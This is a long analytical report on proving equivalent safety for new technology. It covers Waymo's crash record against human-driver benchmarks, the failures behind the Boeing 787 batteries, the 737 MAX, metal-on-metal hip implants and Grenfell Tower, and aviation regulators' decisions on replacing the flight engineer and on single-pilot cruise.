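Three of the rows show no significant difference, but the strength of their evidence varies widely. The worst plausible result is 3% above the human rate for cars struck from behind, but nearly four times the human rate for cyclists. About one in 80 of the human crashes involves a cyclist, so a study needs roughly 80 times as many miles to be as precise about cyclists as about crashes overall. Waymo's later figures, from more than five times the mileage, point clearly to fewer cyclist injuries, though they count injuries rather than all police-reportable crashes.

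### Safer than whom?

Two competent teams can disagree about how safe the average driver is. IIHS put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo put it at 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. IIHS averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive, and dense city streets have more crashes. Waymo comes out well ahead either way, with 76% fewer injury crashes on the IIHS figures and 90% fewer on its own. If the true improvement had been 20%, the choice of area could have determined whether Waymo appeared safer than human drivers.

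Critics also object to the average driver as a standard. Streetsblog (2026) reported the IIHS results under a headline that called the human bar "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. In a made-up example, unimpaired drivers have 1 crash per million miles, and impaired drivers, who account for 5% of miles, have 10. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. An automated system with a rate of 1.16 would then have 20% fewer crashes per mile than the average, but 16% more than unimpaired drivers. Automatic emergency braking is another reason to raise the standard, since by Waymo's account it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes.

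| Comparator | Crashes per million miles | The system's rate of 1.16 is |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.45 | 20% lower |
| Unimpaired driver | 1.00 | 16% higher |
| Unimpaired driver with automatic emergency braking | 0.875 | 33% higher |

The same system is safer than today's traffic but less safe than a sober person driving a modern car. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate, and say that a crash rate below that of human drivers doesn't by itself make a system "safe". Robotaxis would replace ordinary drivers, so the average driver seems the right benchmark for deciding whether to allow them. A company replacing professional drivers, whom it already screens and trains, should have to beat a better-than-average driver.

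Stricter comparators are hard to use because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Police record many of the crashes that involve drunk drivers, but nobody records how many miles are driven sober. For internal testing, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the hazard, but says it can't turn this into a crash rate. The careful and competent driver, the comparator in some driving laws, poses the same problem. The comparison is easier to narrow by car than by driver. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million of its miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models. An advantage this large remains under most changes of comparator.

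Self-driving cars could also be compared with taxi drivers. Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes and rejects a claim by Impact NYC that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a "significantly higher rate" of crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo says that no public source gives taxi crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. The serious-crash rate is also very sensitive to definition. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report classed it as incapacitating or fatal, which leaves about three crashes, so reclassifying one would change its rate by about a third.

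A regulator who looks only at the average can also miss a group that is worse off. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a matched comparison by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which found automated vehicles less likely than human-driven ones to crash in most conditions but over five times as likely at dawn or dusk. The sample included driver-assistance systems as well as automated ones, so the result may not apply to driverless cars. Checking many groups can also mislead, because about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance.

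### What the miles settle

Waymo's record shows that its service has had fewer crashes with injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries than average local drivers would have had on the same surface streets. The differences are too large to be due to chance, and IIHS also found a large reduction using a different method.

The evidence doesn't yet settle whether Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers. IIHS found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but the human rate there, about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, would have produced only about one. A system no safer than people would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the human rate implies about six, so only a count of zero or one would be convincingly lower. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately and includes them in its serious-injury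 category.

It is also unclear how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways, where they have few driverless miles, and in snow, which is rare in all five areas. The results can't be applied to other companies either. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate.

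Jang was able to include every operator by studying what kinds of crashes automated vehicles have, which requires no mileage data. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about one-eighth as often as other vehicles hit them, while human drivers hit and are hit equally often. The result held when Jang left out the dominant operator. But this method can't show whether a fleet crashes too often, because a fleet with a good mix of crash types could still have a high crash rate.

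### When a stand-in misleads

Because deaths are so rare, almost everyone judges safety by surrogate measures, such as engine shutdowns for airliners or drivers' reactions to a truck's beacons. A surrogate is useful for comparing two systems only if it relates to the harm in the same way for both. About one in 18 injury crashes among human drivers involves a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 60 among Waymo's. Applying the human ratio to Waymo would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three. That error understated Waymo's benefit, but a system that rarely had minor crashes and occasionally failed at high speed could look safe by the same method despite a high death rate.

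Injuries are an imperfect measure of how well a car drives, because a robotaxi often has no one inside who could be hurt. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above the severity threshold involved an injury, against 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit for the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

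Towing is a more misleading measure. Analysts often use it as a sign of a serious crash because a driver whose car still runs will usually drive it home. But a robotaxi operator may tow a car with barely a scratch because the car can't resume driving itself. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, collisions while reversing made up about ten times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers'. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no such collisions remained.

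Simulation can provide evidence about events too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence about crashes that people cause, but not about fatal mistakes that only software would make.

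Crash descriptions can also be biased, because the operator usually writes them. Jang used a language model to sort the written reports, instructing it to determine who hit whom from the points of contact alone. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model, working from the operators' accounts, classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main estimate.

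## Where have equivalent-safety approvals failed, and why?

Records as long as Waymo's are rare. Most approvals of something new rest on tests, estimates and comparisons from before anyone used it. Investigators have shown in detail how four of these approvals went wrong: those of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls, a family of metal hip implants, and the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London. The legal route differed each time, and none was an ELOS finding, but in each case someone wrongly judged that a new design was as safe as the rules intended.

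### The 787 batteries: an estimate from the wrong cells

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA it planned to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The agency decided that its battery rules did not adequately cover the ways such batteries fail. Lithium-ion batteries are especially prone to thermal runaway, in which a hot cell sets off reactions that make it hotter. The FAA therefore imposed nine special conditions in 2007. Under one of them, the design "must preclude" self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

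*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces Boeing's safety argument for the 787's battery. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had vented (burst open and released gas or electrolyte). GS Yuasa derived a failure rate from that record, and Boeing concluded that a cell in the 787's battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours.

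Estimating a failure rate from zero failures is a standard method, of which the rule of three is a simple version, but the estimate applies only to cells in similar use. Cells on an airplane go through changes in altitude and must deliver a very high current to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing these conditions with industrial ones.

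On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire on an empty Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At Boeing's predicted rate, the chance of even one such event by then was about 1 in 200. The two events amount to one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events allow only a rough estimate, but even the bottom of the 95% interval is more than 40 times the predicted rate.

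Boeing also misjudged what would happen after a cell failed. Its safety assessment assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would make that cell vent, without starting a fire or spreading to the others. The main evidence was a single test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a battery. The neighboring cells warmed up but did not vent. The test used a preproduction battery at a typical flight temperature, and the battery's case was not grounded (electrically connected to the airframe) as it would be on the airplane. After the 2013 incidents, US and Japanese investigators ran nail tests under other conditions.

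| Nail test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did the failure spread to other cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 50–59°F | No |
| Japanese investigators | No | 86°F | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| US investigators | No | 158°F | Yes |

The failure spread whenever the case was grounded or the battery was at 158°F, its maximum operating temperature. The 2006 test included neither condition. One more test, on a battery installed as it would be in service, might have exposed the problem before the FAA certified the airplane in 2011.

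The NTSB concluded that Boeing had set no design requirements to deal with the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and that the FAA had failed to notice. Part of the explanation is that no certification document linked each special condition to the assumptions and tests that were supposed to satisfy it. FAA engineers and the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf reviewed the safety assessment, but neither group noticed that no certification test put a cell into thermal runaway.

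### The 737 MAX: four seconds to respond

The FAA approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the original 737, by amending the certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design must show that the changes and the areas they affect meet current requirements, but the rest of the design can often stay under older ones.

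The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which altered its handling, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

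The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes an assumption that a pilot would need one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would shift it by about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which should have been manageable. But a single activation could run for about nine seconds and move it by up to 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who needed ten seconds would face more than twice the displacement Boeing had assumed.

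Boeing had a reason to doubt the assumption. The Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second figure. It came from FAA guidance that tells test pilots how long to wait before correcting a fault, and the three-second part dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't know which fault is coming, and several alarms may be sounding at once. FAA studies had found that general aviation pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found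 that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its figure for recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

Approving the changes one at a time also hid a problem with the sensors that fed MCAS. They were the same as on the previous 737 and none of Boeing's changes affected them, so the rule did not require a new review. But MCAS now depended on them, and FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues in its own review of the MAX. The specialists recommended that regulators examine areas "affecting a change" as well as areas affected by one.

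Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers and later extended it to low speeds, but did not consistently update the safety assessments. Separate groups within the FAA received fragments of information about the system. The specialists thought that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have opened an issue paper on it, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's elevator controls.

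The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees, and the specialists heard of undue pressure on some of them. The specialists thought the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers, though they did not object to delegation itself. Three unions that represent FAA certification staff had made a similar complaint in February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval. Their *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017) opposed a plan to cut direct FAA involvement in certification and cited the 787 grounding as evidence against company self-regulation. The unions had jobs at stake, but they gave their warning before the crashes.

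The MAX is an awkward example for both sides of the argument about methods and outcomes. The specialists found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they treated it as a derivative, but the committee staff concluded that a system in which a "compliant airplane" could crash twice in five months was itself flawed. Boeing relied on the four-second figure, which was official guidance. The failure came from an untested assumption about people, and a method standard can contain such an assumption as easily as an engineering analysis can. Any automated system that depends on a person to step in needs a similar figure for how quickly that person will respond.

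### Hip implants: drift through a chain of comparisons

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Since 1976, most moderate-risk devices have reached the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. High-risk devices were supposed to go through premarket approval, which examines safety and effectiveness directly. Congress let existing types of high-risk device use 510(k) temporarily, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending the exception. In December 2012, 19 of these types were still using 510(k), including hip implants in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup.

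The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later Australia's joint registry, which tracks how implants perform, reported that surgeons were having to replace it unusually often. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% were replaced within five years, more than four times the figure for hip implants overall. DePuy withdrew the device worldwide that year. Patients whose implants failed faced a second major operation, and UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) reports that such implants can release chromium into the blood.

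Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the earlier devices behind the ASR XL's claim of equivalence. They went back more than five decades and found 95 devices, including 52 different cups and 15 different balls and sleeves. Many had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because they performed poorly. A manufacturer could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so a new combination of cup and ball could pass even if no surgeon had ever implanted the two together.

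Failure rates can drift upward when each new device is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose the first device fails in 3% of patients within five years, and a regulator accepts each new device if its failure rate is at most 5% higher than its predecessor's. The second device could then fail in 3.15% of patients, a difference that few studies could detect.

| Steps from the original device | Highest failure rate the rule allows |
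|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 3.15% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 8.0% |
| 30 | 13.0% |

Every approval in the chain is correct by its own test, yet the last device fails more than four times as often as the first. The real 510(k) process is looser, because it sets no such numerical margin and often requires no clinical data. In the example, comparing each new device with the original, or with a fixed failure rate, would prevent this decline. A developer of an automated driver who checks each software version only against the last one has the same problem.

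The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed 510(k) at the FDA's request. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), says that Congress intended 510(k) as a temporary measure while the FDA classified the devices already on sale. Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reported the committee's conclusion that 510(k) had no legal basis for screening safety reliably and that reform could not give it one. Equivalence to a predicate is weak evidence of safety if nobody has established that the predicate is safe.

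According to *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*, manufacturers often got metal-on-metal hips approved as equivalent to established implants while marketing them as innovations that would last longer and suit younger patients.

### Grenfell Tower: nobody qualified to judge

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-story public housing block in London, and climbed its newly installed cladding, killing 72 people.

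England's Building Regulations set a pure outcome standard for external walls, which had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", considering the building's height, use and position. Government guidance described ways to comply, but builders did not have to follow it, so a design that departed from it needed no exemption and no formal finding of equivalence. The designers had to satisfy themselves that the wall was adequate, and then the local council's building control department had to agree.

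The cladding panels were thin aluminum sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns fiercely. Behind them was combustible foam insulation, although the guidance called for insulation of limited combustibility on buildings taller than 18 meters. A manufacturer could instead show that a complete wall passed a large fire test. Celotex, which made most of the foam, had passed such a test, but with different panels. The public inquiry found that Celotex had also put fire-resisting boards into the test wall without disclosing them.

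The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found incompetence at almost every stage where someone should have assessed the wall's safety. The architects had no experience of recladding a tower and did not recognize that the panels were dangerous. The fire engineers wrote that the refurbishment would not worsen external fire spread, subject to confirmation in a later version of their report. They never produced that version. The contractors and designers each assumed someone else was responsible for checking the materials. The council's surveyor was overworked and inadequately trained, and did not properly scrutinize the design.

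Inspectors and certifiers were also not independent enough. Private inspectors competed with councils for building control work, which gave both a reason to keep developers happy. Manufacturers paid the bodies that certified their products, and the inquiry found that one of these bodies had been too accommodating to its customers. It also found that manufacturers had deliberately misled the market about how their products burned, so even a competent surveyor would have had bad information.

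The guidance was faulty too. It accepted cladding panels on the basis of a rating called Class 0, which measures how a surface reacts to flame and is a poor guide to how a plastic core burns. Government-funded tests in 2001 had shown that panels of the Grenfell type burned violently, but officials did not publish the results or tighten the guidance. The government later found that similar cladding had been accepted on more than 450 other tall buildings in England.

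### What regulators changed

After the second battery incident, the FAA grounded the 787, then let it return in April 2013 with better insulation between cells, a steel enclosure around each battery and a duct that vents smoke outside. The new design no longer relies on an accurate failure rate, because the enclosure has to contain the damage if the whole battery burns. The special conditions had never required such containment. The NTSB also asked the FAA to require a test that forces a cell into thermal runaway with the battery installed as it is on the airplane, and to consult independent experts when it certifies new technology.

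Boeing rewrote the MCAS software on the 737 MAX to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The FAA required simulator training before pilots flew the airplane again. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened oversight of delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. In 2024, the FAA updated its general rule on system safety assessments. An advisory committee had recommended the update in 2002, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked the FAA to speed it up.

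The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing 510(k), but the FDA kept it. In 2016, the FDA did begin requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal hip replacements, so manufacturers must now show that these implants are safe and effective, even if they resemble devices already on the market.

In England the government partly returned to a method standard. In 2018 it banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 meters, although a review it had commissioned from the engineer Judith Hackitt had recommended keeping an outcome-based system with stronger oversight. The Building Safety Act 2022 then created a regulator that must approve the designs of tall residential buildings before construction starts. The Grenfell inquiry recommended further changes, including legal protection for the title of fire engineer and an independent panel to consider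 whether anyone with a commercial interest should perform building control.

Of these changes, only the ban removed the need to judge the outcome. An inspector can enforce it by looking up a material's fire rating, but it also excludes walls that would be safe despite containing combustible material.

### Approvals that worked and rules that failed

Four failures are weak evidence of how often equivalent-safety approvals go wrong, because each case is famous for having failed. The 787's certification included special conditions on 13 subjects besides its batteries, as well as equivalent level of safety (ELOS) findings, and none of these led to a fleet grounding. A joint FAA and Boeing team reviewed the airplane after the battery incidents and called it "soundly designed", though both organizations were reviewing their own work.

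The airline industry as a whole provides better evidence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that one passenger had died on a US airline in more than a decade. It describes a mixture of special conditions, exemptions and equivalent level of safety (ELOS) findings as typical of projects like the MAX. Regulators have therefore approved many departures from standard rules while the industry kept an excellent safety record. This doesn't prove that each departure was as safe as the rule it replaced, because crashes are too rare to reveal a small loss of safety in one system.

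Failures are harder to identify among medical devices. *Beyond the 510(k)* counts more than 155,000 devices that the FDA has approved or cleared since 1976, about 99% of them through 510(k). The lack of scandal around most of them is weak evidence of safety, because few people are measuring how safe they are. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, researchers who sampled 1,000 cleared devices found published research on only 17.5%. About 4.3% of cleared devices cited a predicate that was under recall, and devices with recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled themselves. The same review cites the argument for 510(k) that premarket approval takes longer and costs more, and that strict requirements could limit innovation.

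Disasters have also happened under method standards. British rules in 1912 set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, had to carry 16 lifeboats and carried 20. Those 20 had room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and about 1,500 died.

Swissair Flight 111 caught fire in flight in 1998 and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators found that the fire had spread along the plastic covering of the airplane's insulation blankets. The covering had passed the required flammability test, in which a technician holds a small sample over a burner. The FAA later ordered airlines to remove the material and adopted a more demanding test.

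## What did regulators decide when automation was to replace a member of the flight crew?

Aviation regulators have allowed equipment to replace the flight engineer in an airliner's cockpit, but not the second pilot, even during the quiet middle hours of a long flight. Regulators compared slides, batteries and engines with other equipment, but these decisions were about replacing a person.

### How the flight engineer left the cockpit

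On early jet airliners, a flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines and the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and pressurization systems. US rules once required an engineer on every airliner certified at more than 80,000 pounds. This was a method standard because it applied regardless of how much work the airplane gave the engineer. In the mid-1960s the FAA replaced it with a test of workload. Under 14 CFR 25.1523, the manufacturer must show that its proposed minimum crew is sufficient for safe operation. The FAA considers each member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kinds of flying it will authorize.

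An appendix to the rule lists six functions that make up the workload: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists factors that increase the workload, such as the number and urgency of procedures.

A manufacturer can use such a list to move a job to machines one duty at a time. For the first DC-9, Douglas put the flight controls within reach of both pilots and the indicators within view of both, and simplified the underlying systems. FAA test crews agreed that two people could manage the airplane.

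The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, opposed two-person cockpit crews. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the union wanted a third crew member on the 737 as an additional set of "eyes, ears, and hands" in case a pilot fell ill or the workload rose. United Airlines flew its 737s with three-person cockpit crews until 1981, and Eastern Air Lines agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member on the 757, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

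### The task force of 1981

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 with a more automated cockpit, for a crew of two. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected and threatened a walkout. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan appointed a three-person task force after an agreement with the union averted the walkout. The members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA official and an Air Force general, and they had 120 days to complete their work.

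McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) described in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* how Douglas and the FAA had tested the airplane. Douglas listed the crew's physical tasks in each phase of flight and compared the time they took with the time available. Pilots from Douglas and the FAA then flew the airplane on a trial airline schedule. Each crew flew for three consecutive days, with more landings and longer hours than most airlines scheduled, and handled staged equipment failures and the simulated loss of a pilot. The evaluators unanimously judged that a crew of two was enough.

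ALPA replied that timing visible actions misses mental work, that test pilots aren't ordinary airline pilots, and that nobody had compared crews of two and three in the same simulated emergencies. It added that the test crews had made numerous errors even though their workload was never high. The task force accepted that the timing method ignored mental effort but found no validated method that did better. It rejected the simulator comparison because differences in training, experience and personality would hide any effect of crew size. Those differences are a fair objection to the experiment, but an effect too small to detect in a simulator could still kill people over millions of flights.

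The task force also compiled its own record of US passenger jet accidents from 1971 to 1980. Its published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews, enough to estimate the intervals in the last column.

| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews | Two-person rate as a multiple of the three-person rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
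| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.63) |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 | 0.84 (0.52 to 1.38) |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 | 0.89 (0.64 to 1.23) |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.65 (1.01 to 2.69) |

Turbulence injuries on the 747 accounted for most of the large gap in the first row, so it is weak evidence about crews. The two crew-related rows favor different crew sizes. Two-person jets made shorter flights, averaging just under an hour compared with nearly two hours for the others, and most accidents happen near airports. The task force therefore preferred to count by departure, which seems right. But even by departure, the record was compatible with two-person crews having 38% more crew-related accidents. The task force concluded that the two groups had "statistically indistinguishable safety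 records" and that two-person crews were therefore at least as safe, which doesn't follow from failing to find a difference.

Some of the evidence favored the union. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-person crews had a significantly higher rate of straying from their assigned altitude. In 37% of the near collisions that three-person crews reported and had seen in time to act, the third member spotted the other aircraft first. The task force discounted these reports because nobody had verified them and the accident record showed no matching difference. It unanimously found that the DC-9-80 was safe with a two-person crew, and said that the planned 757, 767 and Airbus A310 could also be safe with two. It also told the FAA to use better workload measures and to bring airline pilots into certification.

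The later record supports the decision. Nearly every airliner designed since has had a two-person cockpit, and a passenger's risk of dying on a flight has fallen by more than 90% since the early 1980s. This rules out a large loss of safety, but it doesn't isolate the effect of crew size, because collision-avoidance equipment, ground-proximity warnings and better training spread over the same period.

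Individual accidents can be cited for and against replacing the flight engineer. In 2005 the two pilots of a Helios Airways 737 took off with the pressurization set to manual, misunderstood the warning horn and lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died. Pressurization had typically been the engineer's job. But in 1972 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 descended into the Everglades while its three-person crew dealt with a faulty indicator light, and 101 people died.

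### Flying the cruise with one pilot awake

Very long flights now carry three or four pilots, so two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff, climb, approach and landing, but in cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone, and then they would swap. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations.

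Having one pilot alone at the controls conflicts with operating rules, whereas a workload test that does not fix the size of the crew governed the flight engineer's position. In the US, 14 CFR 121.385 requires airlines to use at least two pilots. European rules require two at the controls on every commercial jet and every commercial airplane with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a rulemaking task to consider changing this, provided that safety would be at least equivalent to that of today's multi-pilot flying.

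EASA used EU research money to commission a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares two-pilot flying with the new arrangement in 25 scenarios, from a routine call to air traffic control to a fuel leak or a fire. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed European pilots. It also ran experiments in an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep and fatigue, and in an A350 simulator to study normal flying and failures. In the concept tested, one pilot could be away for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and hear a briefing.

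An incapacitated pilot may collapse or may start making odd decisions. In a 1971 experiment in which pilots faked odd decisions, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues took that average as the benchmark for a machine, and found no equipment that could match a colleague's detection. Cameras can track eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may defeat them. Electrodes on the scalp or chest are too intrusive for pilots to accept. Software that looks for illogical inputs doesn't help during cruise, when even a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but would usually notice a problem later than a colleague in the next seat, and cargo flights may have no attendants.

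Subtle impairment appears to be common. Pilots surveyed for a companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. If that rate held on flights with two 150-minute solo stretches, a pilot would be impaired while alone on about one flight in 100. This figure is rough because the survey relied on memory, left "subtle" undefined and probably included ordinary tiredness.

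In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo stretch. Several of the pilots flying alone believed they had briefly fallen asleep when they were supposed to be awake. The pilots flying alone also reported boredom throughout.

People think poorly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, and the literature suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, however, crews whose rest was interrupted handled an engine fire as well as crews who had not been resting, although the sample was small and the pilot who had been asleep had already been awake for a minute or two. Crews did report trouble working as a team again.

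The proposed safeguard was a fixed recovery period, during which the newly woken pilot would stay out of decisions. Most participants struggled to follow it, and several called it unrealistic in a real emergency, especially if the pilot who had been asleep was the captain. Like the four-second reaction time that Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX, the safeguard depended on how people would behave, but researchers tested this one before anyone relied on it. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

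Two pilots cross-check each other's actions and decisions. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing alone with a medical emergency picked an unsuitable diversion airport, and the error went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. This one mistake doesn't show how often such errors happen, but the team found that software could check only some predictable tasks, and that people checking their own work are prone to repeat their errors.

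**Physiological needs.** The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to wake the resting pilot, who would then be in charge while still groggy.

### What EASA concluded and what it plans

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety can "currently not be demonstrated". EASA says in its summary that equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", but adds that the researchers took current cockpits as their reference and that the finding holds within the limits of the research. The manufacturers had said that they would supply new systems to support a lone pilot but gave no details, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. Under an equivalent-safety test, the failure to demonstrate equivalence is enough to withhold approval, but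 it does not prove that operating with a lone pilot is unsafe.

The decision was no surprise, according to Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, because EASA had already said in its January 2025 safety plan that cockpits would have to change first. The agency now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that lightens workload and monitors the crew's alertness, and to prove it in ordinary two-pilot flying before considering smaller crews. Regulators extended twin-engine flights over the ocean in a similar way, using service data to support each step. Two-pilot flying also helps in testing incapacitation monitors, because the second pilot can tell when the monitor has missed something or raised a false alarm.

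EASA has not reversed this position in 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward separate requirements for AI in each area of aviation, while developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

### Why the second pilot is harder to replace

The two decisions may differ largely because the engineer's job consisted of listed tasks that machines could take over, while the second pilot also does things that nobody wrote down. For example, the appendix's six functions don't include noticing that a colleague has turned pale, is sweating or has stopped making sense, which a second pilot can do simply by being in the cockpit.

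But the engineer also did things that weren't listed. In 1981 the union argued that a third person spotted traffic, caught mistakes and could help if a pilot collapsed, and the NASA reports gave this some support. Regulators could accept losing that help because the two remaining pilots could still watch each other. Mutual checking is weaker with two people than with three, and it ends when only one pilot is on duty, at least until the other wakes.

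The certification rules assume there is a second pilot. The appendix lists incapacitation as a workload factor only where operating rules require at least two pilots, to ensure that the remaining pilot can cope. If regulators allowed one pilot to fly an airliner alone for a whole flight, that item would no longer apply. Nothing else on the list deals with a pilot falling ill, so a manufacturer could satisfy every remaining item with an airplane that had no provision for its only pilot having a heart attack.

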